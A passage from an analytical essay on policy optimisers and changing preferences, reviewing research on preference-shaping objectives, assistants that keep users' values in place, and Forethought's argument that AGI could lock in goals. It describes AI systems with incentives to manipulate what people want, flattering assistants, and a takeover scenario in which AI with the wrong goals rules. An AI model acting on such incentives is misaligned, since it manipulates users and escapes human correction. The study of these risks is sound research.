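Running trials locally eases some of these problems. If one district in ten tries the hourly charge, the other nine avoid any loss. The comparison is also better, because all ten districts have the same weather and petrol prices that month, whereas the results of a citywide trial have to be compared with those of an earlier month. Several districts can also test different options at once, which helps when conditions are drifting. If a city tests ten options one after another, the first result may be out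 of date by the time it has the last.

But local results can mislead. Drivers may avoid the trial district by going through the one next door, which makes the charge look better than it would if it applied everywhere. People also respond differently to a charge they know will end in six months, and few would buy a yearly train pass because of it. A longer trial shows more accurately how people adjust, but it also keeps them under a policy that may be worse for longer. Some policies can't be tried locally at all. A country with one currency can't give each district its own inflation target, so policymakers have to learn from the country's own past or from other countries, whose people may respond differently.

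## Whose values count when values change

A city that tries a policy for several years learns how people respond to it, but living with the policy may also change what they want. Suppose the city closes its main square to cars, and residents object at first but later come to like it. The closure was a mistake according to their earlier preferences but a success according to their current ones. A policy optimiser's objective has to specify which preferences count, and that choice affects what people end up wanting.

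### A model in which policies change preferences

Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, set out a model of this problem called the social choice Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- The state is everyone's present preferences. In their version, this means each person's ranking of the available options.
- The action is the option that the system picks for this round. For a government, this is a policy.
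- The transition probabilities give the chance that each person moves from their present ranking to any other, depending on the policy.
- The reward is a number for each combination of state and action. The system maximises the sum of all future rewards, where a reward *t* years away counts for γ^*t* of its value. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor.

A policy rule in this model assigns a policy to every possible set of preferences. Voting theorists call such a rule a social choice function, so the conditions they have proposed for fair voting rules can also apply to a policy optimiser.

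The main example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group that had over five million members. When the group campaigns for a cause, its members' opinions shift, and the shift should affect which cause it takes up next.

If 100 people each rank three options, there are 6^100 possible states, a number with 78 digits. But if everyone's ranking responds to policies in the same way, the system only needs to track how many people hold each ranking, which leaves about 97 million states. Parkes and Procaccia prove that the best rule is feasible to compute for large groups if there are only a few options and a few types of people. They take the transition probabilities as given, but these would be the hardest part for a real city, which would have to forecast how each policy changes people's minds.

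The choice of reward also matters. One suggested reward gives the system 1 point whenever some option beats every other in majority votes and the system picks it, and 0 otherwise. This democratic-sounding reward gives the system a reason to choose policies that make people agree, because it earns nothing while they are too divided to have a favourite.

### Choosing what everybody likes less

Parkes and Procaccia let the designer rule out certain policies in certain states, and the system then finds the rule that maximises its reward among those that remain. One such constraint is Pareto optimality, which says that if everybody prefers *x* to *y*, the system must not choose *y*. In a longer version of the paper, they call this constraint self-evidently desirable, and write that MoveOn's members "would be outraged" if the group backed a cause they all ranked below another.

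Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, disagree. They replace the rankings with numerical scores, called utilities, and make the reward the sum of everyone's utility. If *y* is likely to lead to a future with high rewards and *x* to one with low rewards, a system that maximises long-run welfare will often choose *y*, even though everyone gives *x* the higher score today. Kulkarni and Neth accept that the unanimity condition may be compelling for a series of votes, but they do not find it compelling for long-run welfare.

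The square shows what is at stake. Let *x* be leaving it open to cars and *y* be closing it. Everyone gives the open square 2 points a year. They give the closed square only 1 point in the first year, but the closure changes their preferences and they give it 3 points in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals per person are:

- Open: 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.
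- Closed: 1 + 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 1 + 27 = 28.

The long-run optimiser closes the square, and would do so with any discount factor above 0.5. The unanimity condition forbids closing it in the first year. Preferences do not change while the square is open, so the condition also forbids closing it in every later year, and the city stays at 20. The city could close the square only through an improvement sequence, if smaller changes that people welcomed at the time happened to lead there.

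Part of this disagreement is about what people are ranking. Residents might dislike a year without parking and still want the square that would follow, just as people dislike roadworks but want the road. If so, they prefer *x* for this year and *y* as a long-term plan, and a system that asked them about whole plans could close the square with everyone's consent. Kulkarni and Neth's argument is persuasive for cases like this. It is much less persuasive if the residents know exactly how the closure would change them and still don't want it, because the system would then be overruling everyone in the city for the sake of preferences that nobody has yet.

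The unanimity condition is also a weak safeguard. In a city of a million people, a single resident who prefers the closed square is enough to lift the ban. Parkes and Procaccia's method can handle a stronger condition, under which the system must choose any option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. That would protect the majority's present wishes much better but would rule out many more changes that people might come to value.

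### Making people easy to please

The total of 28 is the sum of 1 point given by people with the old preferences and 27 points given by people with the new ones. Adding them makes sense only if a point means the same thing before and after the change.

Suppose the city has frequent buses, which everyone scores at 2. The system could cut them to one an hour and run a campaign that teaches residents to expect very little from public transport. Residents would score the service at 1 in the first year and, once they had stopped hoping for anything better, at 3 in each later year. The totals are again 20 without the change and 28 with it, so the system cuts the buses. Lowering people's expectations can be an easier way to raise their scores than improving their lives.

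The choices people make within a single year would not reveal the problem. Suppose after the square closes, residents score the closed square at 3 and an open one at 2. If we subtract 2 from both scores, they become 1 and 0. Residents would still make the same choices, but the closure's total falls from 28 to 1 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is below 20. To justify closing the square, the city would need to know that the later score is worth more than about 2.1 on the original scale.

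Kulkarni and Neth's axioms don't provide this comparison across time. They assume that adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change how the reward ranks the options. From this and three other conditions, Kulkarni and Neth derive a reward that ranks options by total utility under any *given* set of preferences. They also conclude that the reward must be a single increasing function of total utility across all sets of preferences, but their conditions don't imply that. A reward that added 10 points whenever people held the new preferences, whatever the city did, would rank the options in each state exactly as before and so meet every condition. It would also give the system a strong reason to change people's preferences.

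Refusing to make the comparison would leave no way to say that residents gained from coming to love the square or lost from giving up on the buses. Judging partly by what people are able to do, as Sen and Nussbaum proposed, would reveal the harm in the bus campaign, because longer waits and missed medical appointments would count even if residents had come to expect little.

### Judging by earlier, present or later preferences

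*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for an AI system that assists one person. It uses a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the state includes both the person's current way of evaluating things and the condition of the outside world, and each action can change either. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a society whose combined preferences change, but they don't develop that version.

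The simplest example from Carroll and colleagues concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob scores this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. Inaction scores 0. Three rounds of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each round is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, −300 if every round is scored by his initial preferences, and +300 if every round is scored by his final ones. No behaviour is best by both sets of preferences, a situation they call normatively ambiguous.

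They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences score the results:

| Objective | What scores each round | Influence it encourages, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | The preferences held in that round | Changing people so that they give higher scores later |
| Final preferences | The preferences held at the end | Almost any influence that ends in approval |
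| Initial preferences | The preferences held at the start | Holding people to views they might have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The preferences people would have had without the system | No help for people to improve on those preferences, and some unwanted influence remains |
| Current preferences, no influence | As for current preferences, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
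| One round at a time | Present preferences, ignoring the future | Quick gains that do harm later |
| Privileged preferences | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of preferences that people could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

The initial-preference objective looks safest because it gives the system no incentive to make people easier to please, but it can also stop them from changing their minds. The system would leave Bob alone if he started out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and even draw him back if he began to have doubts. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year might not help, because the system would already have kept them the same.

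This objective can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition would encourage him to write, and would continue to do so for years while he scored each round at −10.

Planning only for the short term doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. It stops the system from accepting a loss now to change people for a gain later, but some influence brings an immediate gain. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, and a system that looks only one round ahead ignores the later loss. Long horizons create a different problem. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with one irreversible change of preferences. They prove that if people can give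 higher average scores after the change than they ever could without it, a system that scores by current preferences will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. The square meets this condition, since the long-run average is 3 after the change and 2 without it.

Under the initial preferences, closing the square scores 1 point a year, for a total of 10, compared with 20 for leaving it open. Its total is 28 under the current preferences and 30 under the final preferences. So two of the eight objectives lead to closing the square and five to leaving it open, assuming that leaving it open counts as inaction. The privileged objective could lead to either choice.

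Suppose instead that the square is already closed and residents already like it that way, scoring a closed square 3 and an open one 2. Those five objectives then keep it closed. Both cities have the same two options and the same possible preferences, but the cautious objectives keep whichever policy came first. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what inaction means in practice. This seems harder for a government than for a chatbot, because a chatbot can stay silent, but the square must be either open or closed and shapes people's habits either way.

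The strictest objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, accepts a policy rule only if it does at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences that people could come to hold. Among the rules that pass, it picks one that cannot be replaced by another passing rule that does better under some of these preferences and no worse under the rest. This would allow a treatment that the patient would welcome both now and later. But any reachable set of preferences can be enough to block a change, even a set that hardly anybody would endorse.

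Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story behind an example, while keeping all the numbers the same, may change whether the influence seems acceptable. The square and the buses, for instance, have the same scores but different stories. If they are right, no formula that uses only these scores can be correct in every case, because it would have to treat the square and the buses alike. Carroll and colleagues' examples are small and invented, so they don't show how often each failure would occur, but one counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't always safe.

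### Averaging over past, present and future selves

If no single moment's preferences deserve full authority, one could give some weight to each. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew proposes this for individuals. When he was deciding whether to adopt a child, he saw that his values at the time might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and recommends choosing by a weighted average of their values.

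Suppose the residents' present values get a weight of *w* and their later values get the rest. Closing the square then scores 10*w* + 30(1 − *w*), while leaving it open scores 20 whatever *w* is, because nobody's values change. So the city should close the square if *w* is below one half. Scoring each year by that year's preferences gave 28, which matches this formula when *w* = 0.1. In this example, the current-preference objective therefore gives present values an effective weight that nobody chose, of only 10%.

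It's hard to say how to weight values from different times. If each of the next fifty years counted equally, the present would have a weight of 2%, and the city could impose almost anything that people would come to like. If past values had most of the weight, residents would be bound by views they had given up. Measurement can't settle this, just as it couldn't settle the weights on travel and clean air in the road-charge index.

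Averaging helps with one version of the easy-to-please problem. One test of a nudge, which steers people's decisions without forcing them, is whether those people judge it legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that this test can give the wrong answer when a nudge changes a person's values, since the person may approve afterwards only because of the nudge. Pettigrew looks for a better test using his averaging account, under which both the later approval and the earlier objection count.

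But a system could overcome the objection by changing people more. With *w* = 0.6, the bus cuts score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18, so the system rejects them. If a stronger campaign raised the later score from 3 to 4, the cuts would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22, and the system would accept them.

Moving from a person to a society raises another difficulty. Someone who gives up sleep to raise a child is more or less the same person who later enjoys being a parent. But some residents who lose their parking will die or move away before the square becomes popular, and some of the people who will enjoy it haven't been born yet. Averaging over a city's past and future selves therefore also means trading off the interests of different people, and a resident could reasonably accept such averaging for their own life but not for the city.

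### Limits on how far a system may change people

Another approach restricts how a system may change people, instead of trying to value each change correctly. Bob might say today that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, however happy it would make him. This is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can represent meta-preferences only indirectly, because it scores actions and outcomes, not changes in preferences.

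Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn meta-preferences into constraints. Their system tries to maximise an estimate of people's wellbeing, but it may do so only within five limits:

- Inner coherence. The system should not make a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values conflict too much with each other.
- Reflective endorsement. People should not regret the result too much when they look back on it with the preferences they hold at the end.
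- Bounded influence. The system should not move people's preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity. The factual beliefs on which people's preferences depend should not become less accurate.
- Empowerment. When the system is unsure what people want, it should keep their future options open.

Several limits are better than one here, because one can block a campaign that another would allow. Residents who had learned to expect bad buses might not regret the cuts, so reflective endorsement alone could allow the campaign. The limit on influence might stop it, and the requirement of epistemic integrity would stop it if the campaign lied about what a good bus service costs.

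The limit on influence has two parts. In each round, the system compares people's expected preferences under its own policy rule with those under the baseline rule. The distance must never exceed a fixed maximum, and the sum of the distances over all rounds must stay within a budget. Suppose 30% of residents would want a car-free square if cars were still allowed there, and 34% would if the square were closed to cars. If the maximum is 5 percentage points, the closure meets the first requirement. But if the difference lasts, it adds 4 points to the sum every year, so a budget of 40 points would run out after ten years even though opinions had shifted only once.

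Kanwal and Tran define the budget over a fixed period, where it may be reasonable. A policy optimiser that runs indefinitely would have to keep returning people to the baseline, because even the smallest lasting difference eventually uses up any fixed budget. A limit intended to prevent manipulation would then also prevent lasting moral progress that the system had helped bring about. Counting only new changes in preferences each year could fix this, but many small changes could then add up to a very large one.

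The choice of baseline raises the same question as inaction does. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for making inaction the likely answer in real cases, and they allow baselines other than minimal intervention, such as what a human tutor would do. They also say that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide where existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. That seems right, but somebody then has to decide which of a society's preferences need correcting.

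The name "meta-preferences" also makes the proposal sound more democratic than it is. Kanwal and Tran derived the five limits from their own account of how preferences work, and they haven't asked people which changes they would accept. They describe these limits as one possible set and leave the tolerances open. A government that did ask would get conflicting answers. Some residents might want protection from any official attempt to change their minds, while others might want help to become less attached to their cars. The government would have to combine these answers, and its policies can change people's views about which changes are acceptable. The approach is still useful because it can give Bob's objection some weight even if he would be delighted with the result, but it leaves open whose preferences count.

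### When the group changes but nobody does

The values that a group acts on can shift even if every member's values stay the same, because people differ in how much they care about the future.

Suppose a system adds up the discounted scores of two people, one patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and one impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5. They count equally this year, but the patient person's relative weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, with each year further ahead, reaching 1.8^10, or about 357, after ten years. So the patient person's preferences determine almost everything the system plans for ten years from now, even though it weights both people equally today. The pair's combined discount factor also rises, from 0.7 between this year and next to about 0.9 between years ten and eleven.

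Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show how this affects a decision. Alice and Bob (not the conspiracy theorist) own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In any year they can expand it, which costs each of them $1 million that year instead of earning anything, and then earns each of them $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these discounted values, in millions:

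| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to. The best compromise is to wait two years, by which time Bob's objection has lost most of its weight. But a fixed rule, meaning one that looks only at the present condition of the hotel, can't wait for two years. The hotel is the same each year until they expand it, so the rule has to say either "expand" or "don't". Rolling dice helps a little, since expanding with a probability of one quarter each year has an expected total of about 13.67. (The paper describes this as a one-quarter chance of *not* expanding, but that would give only about 13.25.)

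Bahmani and colleagues prove that fixed rules can fall short in this way even when everyone receives identical rewards, as Alice and Bob do. They also prove that a non-random rule that depends only on present conditions and the number of years since the start is always good enough. After a finite number of years, the rule stops depending on the year and does whatever is best for the most patient person. Less patient people then matter only when the more patient ones are indifferent.

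How long this takes depends on how different the discount factors are. In one example, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes about 760 rounds. If the factors aren't too close together, a computer can find the best counting rule efficiently. Deciding whether any fixed rule reaches a given total is NP-hard, so insisting on a fixed rule can lower welfare without making the problem easier.

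How a policy optimiser weights people's values matters more than how well it computes the best plan. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to wait two years before expanding their hotel, but each year they recalculate the best plan and give themselves equal weight from that date. The hotel and their preferences haven't changed, so each year they again find it best to wait two more years. They never expand, and get 13.50 instead of 14.11. By the values they held each year, they could have made and kept a better plan, so the partnership is stagnating, even though it has made no mistake about the hotel or what either of them wants.

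They could avoid this by keeping to the original date, but Bob could reasonably complain. When the date arrives, a new calculation gives a score of 13.00 for expanding at once and 13.50 for never expanding. This is the same time inconsistency that tempts a government to break its promise of low inflation. A city that kept to such a schedule would have to tell its less patient residents that their wishes count for less this year because of a calculation made several years ago, even though they care about this year as much as anyone.

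## How a system can hold in place the values it measures

Even an objective that follows yearly surveys can go wrong, because the system's earlier policies may have shaped the answers.

Suppose 55% of a city's residents prefer driving to taking the bus. A policy optimiser measures this correctly and spends most of the transport budget on roads. The buses get worse, some riders buy cars, and more children grow up being driven to school. The spending therefore strengthens the preference it was based on, and five years later 65% of residents prefer driving. The optimiser then spends even more on roads.

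The government in the inflation model had false beliefs that its data never contradicted. This system's data are accurate, but its own policy helped to produce the preferences it measures. That isn't always bad, since some residents may have found out that they like driving. But people may gradually lose the chance to develop other preferences.

### When people start to value the number

Measurement can narrow people's values even before a system acts on them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value collapse. In his account, values direct attention, so someone who cares about health notices food, sleep and exercise. A number directs attention more narrowly, to what it measures. Someone who tracks their health by counting steps may stop noticing how badly they sleep, and a student who works for a high grade average may forget about curiosity, which the average leaves out.

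This matters because nobody defines their values perfectly on the first attempt. People improve their definitions by noticing what they have missed, and they notice less once they use a metric to decide where to look.

In the road-charge city, the index covers travel and air quality but not noise. Officials lose their jobs when the index falls, newspapers report it every month, and residents learn to argue in its terms. A survey ten years later might find that people still care about travel and air quality but no longer about quiet, even though nobody ever decided that quiet didn't matter.

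Automation could further entrench the values a system measures. A manager who reads job applications sometimes notices an unexpected strength and changes what the firm looks for. A program that scores applications by the firm's present criteria does not revise them in this way, and the better it scores, the less reason anyone has to read the applications it rejects.

Numbers also have advantages that descriptions lack. The historian Theodore Porter observed that quantifying something strips away context, and that this is what lets people compare and add up information from many places. Numbers can also draw attention to things people had missed, as when an air monitor alerts residents to pollution. Value collapse is therefore a tendency. The account of it rests on examples, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens.

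### Assistants that pull people towards their past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the loop into equations. They imagine a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A list of numbers *V* represents a person's values, *M* is the assistant's model of those values, and *E* is the set of values that would serve the person best in present conditions. For one person, leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the two update equations are:

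- *M*(next) = (1 − λ)*M* + λ*V*
- *V*(next) = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

The first equation makes the assistant's model a weighted average of the person's past values, with gain λ. In the second equation, the person learns from experience at rate *w*, which draws them towards *E*, while the assistant draws them towards *M* with strength α.

Tomašev and his co-authors call α "alignment strength" and acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. Here α measures how strongly the assistant's consistent and convincing advice pulls the person towards the assistant's picture of them. It doesn't measure how accurately the assistant understands the person, or whether the assistant's aims are safe.

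Suppose *E* moves steadily by *v* at every step. In the long run, *V* and *M* move at the same speed but trail behind, just as the road charge trailed a steadily rising target. The gap between the assistant and the person settles at *v*/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by α*v*/λ. To move forward by *v* anyway, the person has to learn *v* + α*v*/λ from experience, and this requires a distance from *E* of

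(α + λ)/(λ*w*) × *v*.

With λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 a step, the distances are:

| α | Person's lag behind *E* | Assistant's lag behind *E* | Gap between person and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

A lag of 0.24 means that the person's values suit the conditions of 120 steps ago. Yet the last column shows that, at the default settings, people use their assistant 99.8% of the time in all three cases. This is because people in the model decide how much to use the assistant only by the gap between its values and their own. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The person's values and the assistant's nearly match, so the person has no sign that both are out of date. An assistant that flatters its user makes the trap harder to escape by hiding even the small gap that exists.

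Faster updating reduces the person's lag. With α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts it from 0.24 to 0.08. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid adjustment may cause oscillations in practice.

They also simulated sudden shocks to *E*. After a shock of 0.8 units, the population took longer to regain 90% of its earlier wellbeing as α increased, and recovery time rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a smaller run, they applied a shock of 1.5 units at step 30. The population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but the one with α = 0.5 was still far from *E* when the run ended at step 150 and had kept using its assistants throughout.

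Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but they also prove that the effects of a shock always die away in this model. At the default settings, the two equations imply that about 37% of the gap would remain at step 150, compared with 6% in the other population. The second population would also reach 6%, about 350 steps after the shock. Because it does recover, though very slowly, it is locked in only in a loose sense.

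The equations also show why the second group keeps trusting its assistants. With α = 0.1, people learn faster than their assistants, notice the growing disagreement, and for a while use them only about 70% of the time. With α = 0.5, the assistants hold people so close that use never falls below about 94%. (Both figures leave out random noise.)

One extension is closer to a policy optimiser because its institutions follow people's values. *E* then depends partly on outside pressure and partly on what the population already wants. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, *E* moves at half the speed that outside pressure alone would produce when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5. People's existing values slow institutional change, which gives people less reason to change their values. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

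### What depends on the assumptions

The lag formula requires only that experience draws people towards *E*. Concluding that the lag *harms* them requires the much stronger assumption that each environment has one best set of values and that moving towards it is an improvement.

Suppose a wave of fear shifts *E* by one unit towards accepting the torture of suspects, and after 20 steps *E* shifts back. With no AI influence, people would move 64% of the way before the fear passed, but with α = 0.5 they would move only 20%, so in this case the lag protects them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish harmful drift from useful drift, and that attachment to past values may sometimes be a safeguard.

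This also means the lagging population isn't necessarily stagnating by the definition used so far, which judges alternatives by the values people hold at the time. If the assistants keep those values from changing, people may not prefer any alternative to what they have. Calling this a loss requires judging their values from outside, or asking which preferences ought to count.

Another assumption is that AI pulls people only towards their past. As evidence that AI can influence people, Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The experiment supports that claim, but the AI moved people away from their earlier views. If an assistant with α = 0.1 also doubled the rate at which its user learned from the world, the lag would be 0.04, the same as with no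 assistant. But if half of what people learn about the world comes through the assistant's picture of them, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

The size of the lags also depends on the drift being steady. In the main simulations, *E* instead takes steps in random directions. That kind of drift alone would produce typical lags of about 0.006 with no AI influence and 0.015 with α = 0.5. Strong influence still increases the lag, but by a factor of a little over two instead of six.

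In the basic model, each assistant learns only its own user's values. A government's system would more likely have one official set for everybody, and Tomašev and colleagues study a version in which the developer chooses such a set. Suppose the best values for two separate communities are +1 and −1, and the official values are 0. If each assistant weights the official values and its user's values equally, then with α = 0.1 the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5 and stay there for as long as the system runs, even if the environment never changes. This seems a more serious problem for public policy than a lag, because waiting doesn't fix it.

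Nobody has measured α for a real assistant, and the model has a fixed population, whereas in real societies young people replace old ones. So the model gives good reason to think that a strong pull towards an outdated picture slows change, but it can't be used to estimate how much today's systems slow it.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Qiu and colleagues study a different mechanism, in which people mistake their own opinions for independent evidence. Suppose Ann tells an AI system that rents will fall. The system learns this and later tells her that rents will probably fall. She takes this as confirmation and becomes more confident, and the system then learns that she is more confident.

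In the model, every participant repeatedly measures the same unknown quantity, with some random error, and combines these measurements with the stated beliefs of those they trust. A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to every other participant's confidence. An entry of 0 means ignoring the other participant, and 1 means trusting them as much as oneself.

The result depends on the matrix's spectral radius, which here is the factor by which recycled confidence eventually grows in each round. Below 1, recycled confidence fades and everyone's belief converges to the truth. Above 1, it grows exponentially, while genuine evidence grows only in proportion to time. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and at least one participant's belief has zero probability of converging to the truth. (The theorem's statement uses the symbol for the average of a participant's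 own measurements, which would still converge. Its proof concerns the combined belief.)

For one AI system and *n* people who talk only to it, the spectral radius is the square root of *n* × *a* × *h*, where *a* is the system's trust in each person and *h* is each person's trust in the system. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.11, the radius is 1.1 and everybody locks in. After 100 rounds, recycled confidence has grown nearly 14,000-fold, while genuine evidence has grown 100-fold.

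A system that learns from a million people would presumably give each one less weight, so a large *n* may not make the condition easier to meet. If its total trust in all of them is 1, the condition becomes *h* > 1, so people would have to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people do lower their trust as groups get larger.

A "false" belief can also be close to the truth, because the theorem rules out only exactly true beliefs. In the example with 100 people, the update rule implies that the final belief would typically miss the truth by 2–3% of the error in a single measurement. I think overconfidence is the greater danger. If the true answer later changed, as it often does in policy, these people would hardly respond to the new evidence.

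To see how this might work in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinion and reported back, and the people revised their views. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Another model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On each topic, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9.

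The instructions probably contributed to this. They said that the authority had expertise, and they required people to give a view in under ten words without calling the issue complex. The authority had to choose from the opinions already in the group, and no new evidence was introduced. The simulation shows that the loop can make opinions converge under favourable conditions, but it's weak evidence that real opinions would become extreme.

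### Evidence from chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also looked for evidence of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. If the loop exists, the variety of people's messages should fall faster after the release of a new version trained on recent human data.

They removed conversations that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure is 1 if the concepts people mention are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. It covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

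Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Better evidence comes from three dates when the site switched to a new version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on exactly those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards on all three dates.

Other measures of diversity gave less consistent results. At one of the switches, four of the six analyses showed no statistically significant change. When Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users and controlled for time, all six analyses pointed towards lower diversity, but only two were significant.

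Even a clear result would leave the cause uncertain, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having newer data. For example, it might be better at some tasks and so attract more questions about them. Chatbot logs are also a poor record of what people value, and they don't measure whether people's views have become harder to change. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) likewise describes as unstudied the complete loop, in which AI systems make people's output more uniform and are then trained on that output.

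### What works against lock-in

Qiu and colleagues name two forces that could pull people out of the feedback loop, fact-checking and AI ability that doesn't come from human opinions. They also suggest that people find more varied uses for a chatbot as they get to know it, which might explain the rise in diversity among GPT-3.5 messages.

These forces should work better for facts than for values. When a bridge collapses after a model predicted it would hold, people learn that the model was wrong, but no similar event corrects the change if a city's residents gradually stop caring about quiet.

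Contact with other people may help stop a system from holding values in place. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of participants revised stories. Groups made up only of AI systems lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that opinions in mixed groups end up less polarised. A mathematical model in *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) has a similar result. The modelled system settles at an acceptable level of performance if dependence on AI is moderate and there is active correction from outside, such as people curating the training data. It settles at a point with little diversity when people contribute less and AI output contaminates more of the data.

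### Could a goal last for millions of years?

All these loops depend on people continuing to hold the values in question, but institutions run by AI might preserve values even if people stopped holding them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues from four premises that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

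Digital storage can preserve detailed goals without loss. Writing keeps only a rough record, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology, but a stored mind could answer such questions. Keeping several copies protects the stored mind from damage. If each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given position, the majority will be wrong there about three times in a million. With five copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million.

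Forethought acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how to build AGI that pursues the goals its engineers give it. It expects engineers to find a way given enough time, because a dominant institution would need only human-level AI and could use slow, expensive methods. If developers are in a race and don't take that time, Forethought argues, the likely result is rule by AI systems with the wrong goals.

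The premise that the goals stay the same while the systems learn seems the weakest to me. An AI system has to learn about a changing world, and its goals depend on concepts that learning may alter. An institution could restart the original mind whenever a hard question came up, or brief many copies in different ways and let them compare their answers. But a mind restarted after 10,000 years would first have to learn what the world had become, and it isn't always clear whether a change in its views is learning or drift. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could ban the arguments that divided them or, in the extreme, stop all progress in philosophy and technology, but then its values would be stable partly because nobody was allowed to examine them.

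One premise is that nobody can overthrow the institution. The institution could keep copies all over the world, and its loyal AI systems could outnumber and watch everyone else. Forethought estimated that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022 prices. But the premise assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, which would be an enormous political change. Forethought is also unsure about computer security, since one successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world, and Forethought doesn't apply the premise to alien civilisations.

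Forethought considers the premises about storage and overthrow solid but is less certain of the other two. It admits that its arguments don't rule out every source of drift. It adds that careful reflection might lead very different institutions to similar conclusions, in which case only those that refused to reflect could preserve their differences.

One objection is that no government has lasted anywhere near this long. Forethought answers that governments have fallen to invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders, and that AGI could remove each of these causes. Removing only one isn't enough, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Forethought cites, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

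A permanent state could be feasible without being likely. Forethought notes that if society had a fixed chance of entering one each year, it would eventually do so. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of this happening within 50,000 years is over 99%. But the chance could fall over time. If it began at 10% a century and halved every century, the total chance would be only about 19%. Forethought replies that a society in which the chance had permanently become tiny would already have stabilised something. That seems correct, but the stable feature could be a lasting ban on permanent regimes, which most people would probably welcome.

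### Commitments that people want to last

A constitution that forbids torture is most useful when a frightened majority wants to allow it. Forethought gives basic human rights as an example of something people might reasonably want to keep forever, and adds that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking over permanently. A ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation needs to hold every year, because civilisation might not survive a single failure.

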